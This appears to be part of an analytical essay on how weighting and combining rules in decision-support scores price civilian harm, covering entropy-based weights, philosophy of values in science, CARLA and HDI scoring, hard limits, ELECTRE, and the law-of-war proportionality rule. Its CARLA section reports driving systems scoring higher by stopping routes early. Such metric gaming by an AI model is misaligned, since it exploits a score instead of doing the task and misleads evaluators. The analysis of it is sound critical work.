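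The information contents method makes each weight proportional to the entropy of the variance shares. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so the method favours a criterion that varies equally in both scenarios. Force protection gets a weight of 0.54 because its variance is split 0.74 to 0.26, more evenly than proportionality's 0.2 to 0.8. Akay and colleagues say elsewhere that a criterion that varies equally should get less weight. Using shares also ignores the size of the variance. Casualties that varied by a tiny but equal amount in each scenario would get the highest possible entropy, so the formula doesn't follow the paper's premise about casualties either.

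The weights of 0.50 and 0.50 don't depend on the data. With only two criteria, whose entropies are E₁ and E₂, the formula reduces to E₁ + E₂ − 1 for both, so it always gives them equal weights unless that value is zero.

The 0.93 comes from comparing the simulated shares p with the expert's prior q by the formula

D = Σ p·log(p/q),

which is zero when they match and grows as they diverge. The expert was nearly right about force protection, with a D of 0.0014, and further off about proportionality, with a D of 0.0193. Proportionality accounts for 93 percent of the total divergence, and that percentage becomes its weight. If the expert had predicted 0.2 and 0.8 correctly, proportionality would have had a weight of zero and Scenario 1 would have won by 15 to 8. A large D might usefully warn testers that the simulation has surprised their expert. But the expert never said how much military advantage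 to give up for the sake of proportionality.

A high weight on an ethical criterion does not necessarily make the recommendation more cautious. With a weight of 0.93 on proportionality, the score favours using the weapon in Scenario 2, which Akay and colleagues describe as the more ethically complex of the two scenarios.

### Whether approved scales answer the objection

Akay and colleagues accept that their weights are not the same as the importance a person would assign. They reply that the utility scales already include importance, because the commander has approved them. When approving a measure, the commander should confirm that it is an acceptable proxy and that its range reflects the importance of the ethical concern.

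This could work in principle, since lengthening a criterion's scale makes it count for more, but their example doesn't show that it does. They define utilities as running from 0 to 1, yet the averages in their table run from 4 to 15, and they don't give the maximum of either scale. If both scales run to 20, converting them to 0–1 leaves the scenarios in the same order. If force protection runs to 20 and proportionality to 10, Scenario 1's averages become 0.75 and 0.40 and Scenario 2's become 0.40 and 1.00. The weights of 0.54 and 0.46 then put Scenario 2 ahead by 0.68 to 0.59, whereas Scenario 1 is ahead in the published table.

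If the commander did set the scales so that a point of force protection and a point of proportionality are worth the same to her, however, adding the points gives the answer she approved, and Scenario 1 wins by 19 to 18. Unequal weights would change trade-offs she had already settled. With weights of 0.07 for force protection and 0.93 for proportionality, a point of proportionality counts as much as about 13 points of force protection, and Scenario 2 wins. The reply, if correct, is therefore a reason not to compute weights at all.

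Akay and colleagues start from a real practical problem, since no commander can judge every situation in a large simulation. But she could state her trade-off rates once, before the simulation begins, and the software could apply them throughout. The method that uses an expert's prior already requires someone to answer questions in advance, but that person forecasts variance, while the score needs a judgment about how much of one thing to give up for another.

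### Can anyone keep values out?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether technical experts can leave value judgments to others. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses that evidence can't make certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

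Statisticians have conventions for how much risk of error to accept, such as a 5 percent risk of a false positive. Rudner cites a textbook author who admitted that the usual levels became established without any rigid theoretical justification. Equal weights are a similar convention. They are often convenient because people don't have to choose weights each time, but somebody is still worse off if the convention suits the case badly.

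The best reply came from Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists should supply the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let decision-makers apply their own values. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child, so no single verdict on the batch, even one based on the doctor's stricter standard, can suit both the doctor and the vet.

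Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that the objection was among the strongest against his view, and that such difficulties might be fatal to it. In her later essay *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas presses Rudner's point again and writes that, to her knowledge, his critics never addressed it. Jeffrey did address it, but only in a paragraph, and he did not resolve it.

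Some philosophers have since looked for stronger arguments for Rudner's conclusion. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends a version of it for scientists who advise policymakers. Decision-support AI that gives a commander a ranking is in much the same position as those advisers.

Even if Jeffrey's view is correct, it does not justify equal or computed weights. He leaves value judgments to the user, and the weights in a composite score are value judgments. A developer who builds them into the software and shows the commander only the totals has made the kind of choice that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the doctor and the vet.

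Estimates can depend on value judgments beyond the choice of which deaths to count. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extends Rudner's argument from accepting hypotheses to choosing methods, classifying data and interpreting results. She discusses a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting too few tumours makes dioxin look safer and leads to weak regulation, while counting too many leads to needless costs, so a scientist unsure how to classify a slide has a reason to consider which mistake would be worse.

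Douglas argues that values should matter only in deciding how to handle the risk of error. They aren't evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. The same risk arises when a casualty model must classify a person in drone footage who may or may not be a fighter. If its developers require strong evidence before the model counts anyone as a civilian, a plan's expected civilian deaths may fall from 8 to 5 before anyone sets a weight.

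## Adding, multiplying and hard limits: how the combining rule prices harm

After settling the estimates, scales and weights, a developer still has to choose how to combine them. The scores for Plans A and B so far have all been sums, and a sum limits how much one bad result can lower the total. With a weight of 0.2 on civilian harm, a plan with the most deaths the scale allows loses 0.2 points, so it still scores 0.8 if it is perfect otherwise.

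The usual alternative is the weighted product,

P = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × ... × vₙ^wₙ,

which raises each scaled value to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A zero on any criterion with a positive weight makes the whole score zero. With the staff's original weights and scales, Plan A still wins, by 0.786 to 0.602, but the trade-off rate is no longer a constant 1.25 deaths per hour. In the product, a small gain counts for more where the value is already low. An hour offsets 1.0 death at Plan A's values and 4.75 at Plan B's, because Plan B is slow.

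People often recommend multiplying to guard against very bad results, and it does so near the bottom of the scale. Plan A would lose less than 0.01 points if its expected deaths rose from 0 to 1, about 0.07 if they rose from 18 to 19, and the remaining 0.48 if they rose from 19 to 20. But multiplying guards against very bad results on every criterion, including speed, so a plan that took the full 24 hours would score zero even if it were certain to succeed and caused no deaths.

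A product also depends less on units than a sum does. If an analyst multiplies raw quantities, measuring one of them in minutes instead of hours changes every plan's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This doesn't help much with deaths, because fewer is better and the analyst has to convert the count into a score that rises as deaths fall. Subtracting deaths from a maximum makes the score depend on an arbitrary endpoint again, and dividing by the number of deaths would give any plan with zero expected deaths an infinite score.

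### A driving score built by multiplication

CARLA is an open-source simulator for autonomous driving research. Its public leaderboard ranks driving software by its performance on set routes through simulated traffic. The score for each route is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls with each offence. The final score is the average over all routes.

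CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplies the penalty by 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each collision with another vehicle, 0.65 for each collision with a fixed object, 0.70 for each red light run and 0.80 for each missed stop sign. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps those numbers and adds penalties for failing to yield to emergency vehicles, getting stuck in a scenario and driving too slowly.

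Three missed stop signs multiply the score by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, which lowers it about as much as hitting one pedestrian. The organisers say that the coefficients reflect severity, but they don't state this equivalence, so readers have to calculate it. It is also easy to change. According to *LangProp* (2024), the designers of a related benchmark, Longest6, removed the stop-sign penalty by setting its coefficient to 1.0.

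The number of points lost for hitting a pedestrian depends on how well the software has done otherwise. A collision takes 50 points from a perfect run but only 5 from a run that would have scored 10. The loss also depends on how the collisions are spread across routes, because the leaderboard multiplies penalties within a route and averages scores across routes. Software that hits two pedestrians on one route and drives a second route perfectly averages (25 + 100)/2 = 62.5. If it hits one pedestrian on each route, it averages 50. Probably nobody intended the penalty to be smaller when both collisions happen on the same route.

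### Why entrants stopped driving

Suppose a car hits another vehicle three times in the first half of a route and would hit three more in the second half. If it stops halfway, it scores 50 × 0.6³ = 10.8. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.6⁶ = 4.67. Finishing doubles the distance, but the three extra collisions multiply the score by 0.216, so the car scores higher if it stops halfway.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop. If a car's infractions multiply its score by a factor I for every kilometre, then after a fraction x of a route L kilometres long it scores about

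100 · x · I^(xL),

which is highest at x = −1/(L · ln I). On routes averaging 10.3 kilometres, stopping early pays whenever I is below 0.907. Zimmerlin and colleagues put their own system at 0.43, which made the best stopping point 1.18 kilometres. They entered a version that stopped after 1.5 kilometres.

Zimmerlin and colleagues measured the effect on a set of validation routes. Without early stopping, their system completed 68.5 percent of the distance and scored 0.96. When it stopped after about a kilometre, it completed only 11.5 percent but scored 5.10, about five times as much. They came second in the 2024 challenge. The winner, *CarLLaVA* (2024), completed only 18.1 percent of the test distance, and Zimmerlin and colleagues infer from such low figures that every good entry was stopping early, on purpose or in effect.

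Stopping early was a rational response to the formula, and in one sense a safe one, since a stopped car is less likely to hit people. But it made the ranking nearly useless for its purpose, because an engineer could gain more by choosing when to stop the car than by improving how it drove.

### The 2025 repair and the price of a pedestrian

In March 2025 the organisers changed the rule. CARLA Leaderboard explained that entrants had been looking for "the best possible moment to stop" instead of trying to finish, and blamed the exponential penalty. In CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is

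1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions).

A vehicle collision now has a coefficient of 0.70. The car that stops halfway after three collisions scores 50/(1 + 2.1) = 16.1, and the car that finishes with six scores 100/(1 + 4.2) = 19.2. Finishing earns a higher score than stopping early for any car whose infractions are spread evenly along the route. If k is the sum of the coefficients the car would collect over the whole route, its score after a fraction x of the route is 100x/(1 + kx), which always rises with x.

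A car that can predict collisions may still score higher by stopping early. With a clean record at the halfway point, it has 50 points. If it predicts two vehicle collisions in the second half, finishing would leave it with 100/2.4 = 41.7. The organisers' claim that early stopping would no longer be a valid strategy is therefore a little too strong. Still, stopping because the road ahead is too dangerous is much closer to good driving than stopping after a kilometre regardless of what lies ahead.

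The new coefficients barely change the penalty for a single infraction, but they greatly reduce the penalty for repeated infractions, as the scores for a completed route show.

| Infraction | Multiplier, 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient, 2.1 | Score after one, 2.1 | Score after four, 1.0 and 2.0 | Score after four, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
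| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 58.8 | 13.0 | 26.3 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 62.5 | 17.9 | 29.4 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| Missing a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 50.0 |

Under the new rule, four missed stop signs lower the score exactly as much as hitting one pedestrian. Under the old rule, about three did, so hitting a pedestrian now counts for more relative to missing a stop sign. But hitting a second or third pedestrian now takes off fewer points than before. On a completed route, the first three pedestrian collisions lower the score from 100 to 50, 33.3 and then 25, so the second takes off 16.7 points and the third 8.3, compared with 25 and 12.5 under the old rule. If a car had already hit six vehicles, hitting a pedestrian used to halve its remaining score. It now reduces that score by 16 percent, from 19.2 to 16.1.

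Some decline of this kind is hard to avoid in a score that can't go below zero, because the deductions for any number of collisions can't total more than 100 points. The organisers could have let scores go negative and deducted a fixed amount for each collision, so that hitting a tenth pedestrian lost as many points as hitting the first. But a car that lost more points per kilometre than it gained, on average, would then have scored better by staying at the starting line.

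The rule for slow driving shows how small penalties can add up. Software that fails to keep up with nearby traffic gets a penalty of up to 0.4 each time it completes a quarter of the route. If the rule is read literally, a car that was far too slow throughout would get a total penalty of 1.6 and score 38.5, below the 50 it would get for driving at a normal speed and hitting a pedestrian. The published criteria don't specify how large the speed gap must be for the full 0.4, so cars may seldom reach that total in practice. Penalising very slow driving makes sense because it can cause crashes, but that hardly justifies scoring it below hitting a pedestrian.

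Zimmerlin and colleagues had instead proposed keeping the multipliers but applying them to infractions per kilometre, so that a car with a steady rate of infractions gains the same amount from each kilometre. This also makes the penalty for a collision depend on the distance driven. Hitting one pedestrian in a single kilometre still halves the score, but hitting one in ten kilometres lowers it by only 7 percent.

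That made scores much higher, so in their experiments they multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2 to lower them. The factor for hitting a pedestrian went from 0.5 to 0.1, and the same scaling takes the factor for running a stop sign from 0.8 to 0.16. This changed the relative weights of the infractions, even though multiplying every factor by the same number looks neutral. Hitting a pedestrian originally lowered the score as much as running 3.1 stop signs, but after the scaling it was equivalent to only about 1.3. Raising every factor to the same power would have lowered the scores without changing the relative weights.

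Researchers have begun to treat the old results as unreliable. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) calls the old formula flawed and evaluates its systems with the corrected one, without early stopping. Its results also show how the remaining weights can decide which system ranks higher. Driving software trained from scratch went farthest and had the fewest collisions, 1.583 per kilometre. A fine-tuned version had 1.609 but committed fewer other infractions, and it scored higher, 5.07 against 4.88. The gap in collisions is small and may be chance, but choosing between the two by driving score would mean accepting slightly more crashes for better compliance with other rules.

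### A near-zero component in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index switched from adding its three components to multiplying them in 2010 because, in a sum, high incomes could make up for very short lives. The index is now the cube root of the product, so a low value on any component pulls the whole index down.

Martin Ravallion's figure of 51 cents for a year of life in Zimbabwe follows from that change. The index measured life expectancy from a floor of 20 years and the logarithm of income from a floor of $163. Keeping the product constant while life expectancy changes by a year requires an income change of about

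y · ln(y/163) / (e − 20),

where y is income per head and e is life expectancy. Zimbabwe's income was $176 and its life expectancy 47, which gives 50 cents. With an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, the same formula gives about $4,800, roughly half of Ravallion's figure for the richest countries.

Zimbabwe's figure is so low because its income was barely above the floor. Its income component was therefore close to zero, so a few cents raised it by a large percentage, and the effect on a product depends on the percentage change. If income had doubled to $352 with the same life expectancy, the implied value of a year of life would have risen twentyfold, to about $10. The earlier version of the index, which added its components, valued a year at about a tenth of average annual income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe. The switch to multiplying was meant to stop income from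 making up for short lives, but it made this far easier in the poorest country.

A dollar matters more to someone living on $176 a year than to someone living on $50,000, so defenders of the multiplicative index can argue that a year of life should be worth fewer dollars where incomes are low. But the old index already allowed for this by putting income on a logarithmic scale, and the argument doesn't explain why doubling a very low income should multiply the value of a year by twenty. Defenders can also object that Ravallion's figures convert everything into money, while the index measures what people are able to do and be. Ravallion didn't want to go back to simple addition. He argued that a different formula could have avoided most of the odd trade-offs while still limiting how far one component could make up for another.

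### Hard limits

Sums and products both let gains on other criteria offset harm. A hard limit instead removes any option that fails a requirement, such as no more than 10 expected noncombatant deaths, and the staff then ranks the remaining options by some other rule. Plan A passes with 8 expected deaths, but if its estimate rose to 11, it would be removed no matter how fast it was.

A hard limit is the most direct way to stop greater speed from offsetting any number of deaths. It can also reject every plan on the list, in which case the staff knows to look for another. But somebody has to choose the number, and choosing 5 instead of 10 would leave this staff with a plan that takes 12 hours longer and is five percentage points less likely to succeed. Below the limit, deaths count only as much as they do in the second rule, which ranks the surviving plans. If the staff ranks those plans by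 speed alone, a plan with 9 expected deaths ranks as high as an equally fast plan with none.

A limit also puts great pressure on estimates close to it. No casualty model can reliably distinguish 9.9 expected deaths from 10.1, yet that difference decides whether the plan survives, and a staff that likes the plan has a reason to favour the lower figure. It matters too what the limit applies to. A one in ten chance of killing eighty people passes as 8 expected deaths, but a rule that no plan may have more than a 5 percent chance of killing twenty would reject it. (The casualty thresholds that militaries use in targeting mostly work differently, by sending the decision to a higher commander.)

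CARLA's leaderboard has hard limits, but none for collisions. It ends a route if the car strays more than 30 metres from its path or does nothing for 180 seconds, but not if it hits a pedestrian. This is defensible in a research competition, because if one collision reduced a route's score to zero, systems that collide more than once per kilometre would all score close to zero on ten-kilometre routes, and nobody could tell which was improving.

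Shorter tests make strict rules more practical. Bench2Drive, which runs in the same simulator, has 220 routes of about 150 metres with one dangerous situation each. Besides the driving score, it reports a success rate, which counts a route only if it scores 100. The two measures can rank systems differently. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* reproduces results in which a system called SimLingo has a driving score of 85.07 and a success rate of 67.27 percent, while its simpler base version has 85.94 and 66.82 percent. The difference in success rate is a single route. The success rate also treats missing a stop sign the same as hitting a pedestrian, because either one fails the route.

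Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, test only critical situations in which a safe manoeuvre exists, so that any incident is the autopilot's failure. Their results for four autopilots differed significantly from the CARLA leaderboard's. The two evaluations used different test situations as well as different ways of judging them, so the combining rule can't explain the whole difference. They recommend using both kinds of test, with statistics for ordinary driving and case-by-case analysis for critical situations.

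Some developers set a hard limit by multiplying the score by a factor that can fall to zero. NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, takes a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision, then multiplies it by one factor that can drop to 0 if the car causes a collision and another that is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. *CaRL* (2025) uses a similar method in a reward for training driving software. Driving on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane multiplies the credit for progress by 0, speeding reduces it gradually to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit, and breaking all six comfort constraints halves it. A zero factor only withholds credit, so a car on the sidewalk scores no worse in that part of the reward than a car standing still.

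### Strict priority and vetoes

With a strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic rule, the staff ranks the criteria and compares plans on the first, moving to the second only if the plans tie, and so on. No weights are needed. If civilian harm comes first, Plan B wins, and would still win if it were expected to kill 7.9 people instead of 1 and took a month longer. If success comes first, Plan A wins because it is five percentage points higher on success, even if it kills thousands.

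Treating small differences as ties, the obvious remedy, can produce a cycle in which every plan loses to another. Suppose two plans tie on deaths when they differ by no more than one expected death, and the faster plan wins a tie. Plan P has 1 expected death and takes 18 hours, Plan Q has 2 and takes 12, and Plan R has 3 and takes 6. Q beats P because it is faster, R beats Q for the same reason, and P beats R because it has two fewer expected deaths. The staff's choice then depends on the order in which they compare the plans.

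ELECTRE, a family of methods that Bernard Roy began developing in France in the 1960s, gives each criterion something like votes and a veto. In a simple version, one plan outranks another if the weights of the criteria on which it is at least as good add up to at least some threshold, say 0.7, and it is not worse on any criterion by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

Plan A is better on success and speed, which have 0.8 of the weight, so it passes the first test. It is expected to kill 7 more people than Plan B, so it passes the second test if the veto threshold for deaths is 10 but fails if the threshold is 5. In that case, Plan B wouldn't outrank Plan A either, since it is better on only 0.2 of the weight. ELECTRE would then leave the two plans unranked, and the commander would have to decide. This result accurately reflects that the rule can't settle the question, though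 a developer who wants one number on a screen may see it as a defect.

The weights in ELECTRE measure each criterion's voting power, not trade-off rates. Voting power is close to what people usually mean by importance, so Munda and Nardo's objection to reading the weights in a sum as importance doesn't apply. The table shows each rule's result as Plan A's expected deaths rise and everything else stays the same. Rules that need weights use 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

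| Rule | Result at 8 deaths | When Plan A stops winning |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Plan A | 18.5 deaths |
| Weighted product | Plan A | About 16.8 deaths |
| Hard limit of 10 deaths, then weighted sum | Plan A | Above 10 deaths |
| Priority to success | Plan A | Never |
| Priority to civilian harm | Plan B | Already behind |
| ELECTRE, veto threshold of 10 deaths | Plan A | Above 11 deaths, when neither outranks the other |

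The hard limit and the veto have almost the same effect here only because Plan B is expected to kill so few people. A veto depends on the gap in expected deaths between two plans. If Plan A were expected to kill 85 people and Plan B 80, the gap would be only 5, so Plan A would still outrank Plan B under the veto, but the hard limit would reject both.

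## Whether civilian harm and military advantage can share one scale

Some lawyers and philosophers would say it is right that ELECTRE leaves Plans A and B unranked, because they think no exchange rate between civilian lives and military gains is correct. In their view, if a score ranks every pair of plans, part of that ranking must be made up. A developer may instead see the missing ranking as a gap that a better rule would close. Decision analysts reply to the lawyers and philosophers that commanders make this exchange whenever they approve or reject an attack, and that leaving the rate unwritten doesn't make it more accurate.

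### The proportionality rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (reproduced in Drinkall). Lawyers therefore judge an attack by what the commander could foresee rather than by how it turned out.

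The article contains no number and no unit for civilian harm or military advantage. Heavy civilian losses may be lawful if the military gain is critical, and even minor losses may be unlawful, according to *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point.

A weighted sum is a poor model of this rule, partly because the rule sets a limit and doesn't rank the attacks that fall within it. The choice between lawful plans falls more under article 57, which requires planners to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm. Since Plan B has nearly the same chance of success as Plan A and seven fewer expected deaths, a lawyer would want to know whether the operation needs those twelve hours. The weighted sum raises Plan A's score for them whether or not it does.

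The rule also applies to smaller units than most plans. It weighs the harm expected from a specific attack, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* explains, and a course of action may contain dozens of attacks. Suppose Plan A consists of eight attacks, of which seven harm nobody and the eighth kills eight people in order to destroy an empty truck. The eighth is almost certainly unlawful, but Plan A still scores 0.795. (Some military manuals allow commanders to judge an attack's advantage as part of a broader operation. The Lieber Institute says this doesn't change the structure of the rule.)

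### Four questions from the Kosovo war

In 2000, a committee advised the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to investigate NATO's bombing campaign of the year before. NATO had flown 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians. The committee thought the proportionality rule was easy to apply at the extremes. An air force may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. The committee thought most cases were harder, because comparing civilian harm with military advantage is often a comparison "between unlike quantities and values".

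The committee listed four questions that it regarded as unresolved:

- What relative values should a commander assign to military advantage and to civilian harm?
- What should the totals include?
- Over what time and area should the commander measure them?
- How much danger must the commander's own troops accept in order to spare civilians?

An engineer building a composite score has to answer nearly the same questions when choosing the weights, the criteria, the scope of the estimates and the trade-off rate between friendly and civilian deaths. The committee didn't think these questions had general answers. It wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably assign different values, and that commanders from different military traditions might disagree in close cases. It recommended using the values of a "reasonable military commander" and expected such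 commanders to agree in many cases that an attack was clearly disproportionate.

Agreement about clear cases does little to show which weight is right. With almost any weight a developer might choose, a system would reject the attack on the refugee camp and allow the one on the ammunition dump, so it could get both right and still be badly wrong about the cases in between.

The committee decided one of its most difficult cases without weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A NATO crew bombed a railway bridge at the Grdelica gorge in Serbia just as a passenger train was crossing, then dropped a second bomb on the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee considered the bridge a legitimate target and concluded that the crew had not aimed at the train. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb, but all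 of them opposed an investigation. They disagreed about what the crew could have known and done in a few seconds, so assigning relative values to the bridge and the passengers would not have resolved the question.

### Values without a common unit

Philosophers call values incommensurable when they "lack a common measure" (Chang, 2013). In the same encyclopedia entry, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang complains that the term covers a jumble of loosely related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two main meanings. Some writers use the word when people can say which of two things is better but not by how much. Others, including Joseph Raz (1986), use it only when the two things cannot even be ranked.

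If lives and military gains are incommensurable only in the weaker sense, the proportionality rule can still be applied, since a commander can judge harm excessive without saying how excessive it is. But a trade-off rate of 1.25 deaths per hour has no basis, because setting a rate requires measuring how much each is worth. If they are incommensurable in Raz's stricter sense, some comparisons between them have no answer, and in those cases the proportionality rule itself is hard to apply.

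The main argument that such cases exist is the small-improvement argument. Suppose Plan A's expected deaths rise to 18.5, the point at which the weighted sum gives both plans 0.690. A commander studies the plans and can't say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to Plan A, however slight, should make it the better plan. Now suppose Plan A would finish ten minutes sooner, which puts it ahead by 0.002 in the weighted sum. The commander still can't say that it is better than a plan with 17.5 fewer expected deaths. So the plans can't have been equal before, although neither was better.

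One reply is that the commander doesn't know the correct ranking. If there is one, the right rate exists and more thought might bring her closer to it. Another is that "better" is vague, like "tall", and has no sharp boundary. It is hard to rule out either explanation by describing how the choice feels, because she would hesitate in the same way whichever was true.

Ruth Chang accepts the argument but draws a milder conclusion than Raz does. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) holds that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par" and supports it with what she calls the chaining argument. In the case of the two plans, the argument starts with a version of Plan A that kills 10,000 people. That version is plainly worse than Plan B, so the two are comparable. If the deaths are then reduced one at a time,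 with everything else the same, no single reduction seems large enough to make comparable plans incomparable. So the plans must still be comparable at 18 deaths, where neither seems better. Critics may object that this resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to make the difference, yet the heap eventually disappears.

If Chang is right, commanders can compare plans sensibly, but no single set of weights can reproduce their comparisons. A developer could get closer by giving the software a range of acceptable rates and letting it rank two plans only if every rate in the range produces the same order. With 8 expected deaths, and with a percentage point of success still worth half a death, Plan A wins at any rate above 0.375 deaths per hour. A commander who accepted rates from 0.2 to 1.25 would get no ranking, while one who accepted rates from 0.5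 to 1.25 would see Plan A ranked first. The ends of the range are still value judgments, and probably too exact, but the range lets the software leave some choices open.

### Does every choice imply a rate?

DeWees and colleagues, the Air Force officers who want commanders to set the values and algorithms to do the rest, argue for writing those values down as numbers. They describe a pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles. She can attack from long range in relative safety or go in close, where she is more likely to destroy the missile and more likely to die. Either choice puts a value on lives and on destroying the missile. They don't expect pilots to calculate expected utility in the cockpit, but an algorithm can't make the trade-off unless somebody supplies a number.

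They would help commanders work out their numbers by showing them realistic hypothetical choices. They also expect commanders to record judgments explicitly, for example that a target is worth a 12 percent chance of a particular service member dying. Subordinates, and potentially machines, could then act on the commander's values when she is out of contact, and investigators could trace a decision back to the person who set those values.

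These are real advantages, especially the second. But their examples give numbers only for military losses (an aircraft carrier, a fighter jet, the service member on the mission). They include bystanders among the things a pilot must value but never assign one a number, even though that value is the most disputed.

Their premise is also weak because one choice sets only a limit on the rate. Suppose a point of success is worth half a death to a commander. If she picks Plan A over Plan B, she acts as though an hour is worth more than 0.375 deaths, but her rate could be 0.4 or 40. Further choices narrow the range only if they are consistent. If a week later she rejects a plan that would save 12 hours but cause three more expected deaths, all else being equal, she acts as though an hour is worth less than 0.25 deaths, and no single rate fits both choices.

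An analyst might say that she made a mistake in one of her choices. Enemy reinforcements may also have been on their way the first time, making hours more valuable, so a fixed weight would have been wrong anyway. Or the plans may have been on a par both times, and either choice was reasonable. Her choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

Psychologists have other reasons to doubt that people have stable rates for trading civilian harm against military advantage. In *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, Quist summarises an article in which the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen describe two biases. The first, psychic numbing, is the weak response to numbers that people also show when asked to pay to save birds. The second, the prominence effect, leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. In foreign policy that is usually national security,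 so people almost always put it ahead of the lives of distant strangers, however many there are. A commander's implied rate may therefore depend on how many victims the plan has and on whether anyone has mentioned security.

Slovic and Cohen conclude that leaders should use more structured decision analysis. If intuition is this unsteady, it is a bad source of weights, but also a bad way to decide without them. So DeWees and colleagues are probably right that a commander using such software should state a rate and take responsibility for it. She may not have had a rate beforehand, so the one she states is better understood as a policy she adopts, and should be ready to defend and change, than as a measurement of her values.

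### Asking the experts for a number

If there were a correct or even a customary rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, people who study and practise the law of war would probably know roughly what it is. To test this, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. They asked participants how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each scenario. The researchers then checked whether the experts agreed with one another, whether their answers responded to the factors that ought to matter, and how well they resisted bias.

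Unlike the public, experts and officers did well on the relevant factors and showed that they understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group reached reasonable agreement on how to apply it. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an article about the experiment, adds that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. It also quotes Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, on the coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths: "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". In a composite score, this coefficient is called a trade-off rate.

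The institute's article doesn't give the range of the experts' answers. If the range was wide, a middle figure would represent hardly any of the experts, as may be true of the weights fitted to the six military dilemmas. The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on the protection of civilians even when armies try to follow the rule, which suggests that the answers differed widely.

Disagreement among experts undermines the committee's idea of relying on the reasonable military commander. If actual commanders give very different numbers, a developer can't determine which number to use by appealing to a reasonable one. The disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since experts also disagree about questions that have one. But the results also resemble incommensurability in the weaker sense, because the experts evidently understood which way the relevant factors should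 push the answer but disagreed about how far. To distinguish this from ordinary disagreement, researchers could give the same people the same cases twice, or repeat the cases with small improvements.

Two responses to the experiment propose alternatives to finding a number. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article, argues that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggests understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person acting. Cohen, speaking for the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on the steps an army takes before it decides to attack and on how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. His proposal is easier to check, because an investigator can find out whether a staff looked for civilians or considered another weapon. But a staff could follow every step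 carefully and still approve an attack, however many deaths it expected.

### The casualty cutoff

The American military did put a number on civilian deaths, but used it to decide who must approve a strike. The noncombatant casualty cutoff value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which, according to Drinkall, a strike goes to a review in which the secretary of defense or the president must approve it. He stresses that the value isn't a legal standard.

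| | Weight in a composite score | Casualty cutoff | Proportionality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more expected death | Lowers the score | None, unless it takes the strike over the cutoff | Makes the attack harder to justify |
| Role of military advantage | Offsets deaths at a set rate | None | Determines how much harm is excessive |
| Result | An order of plans | A level of approval | Lawful or unlawful |

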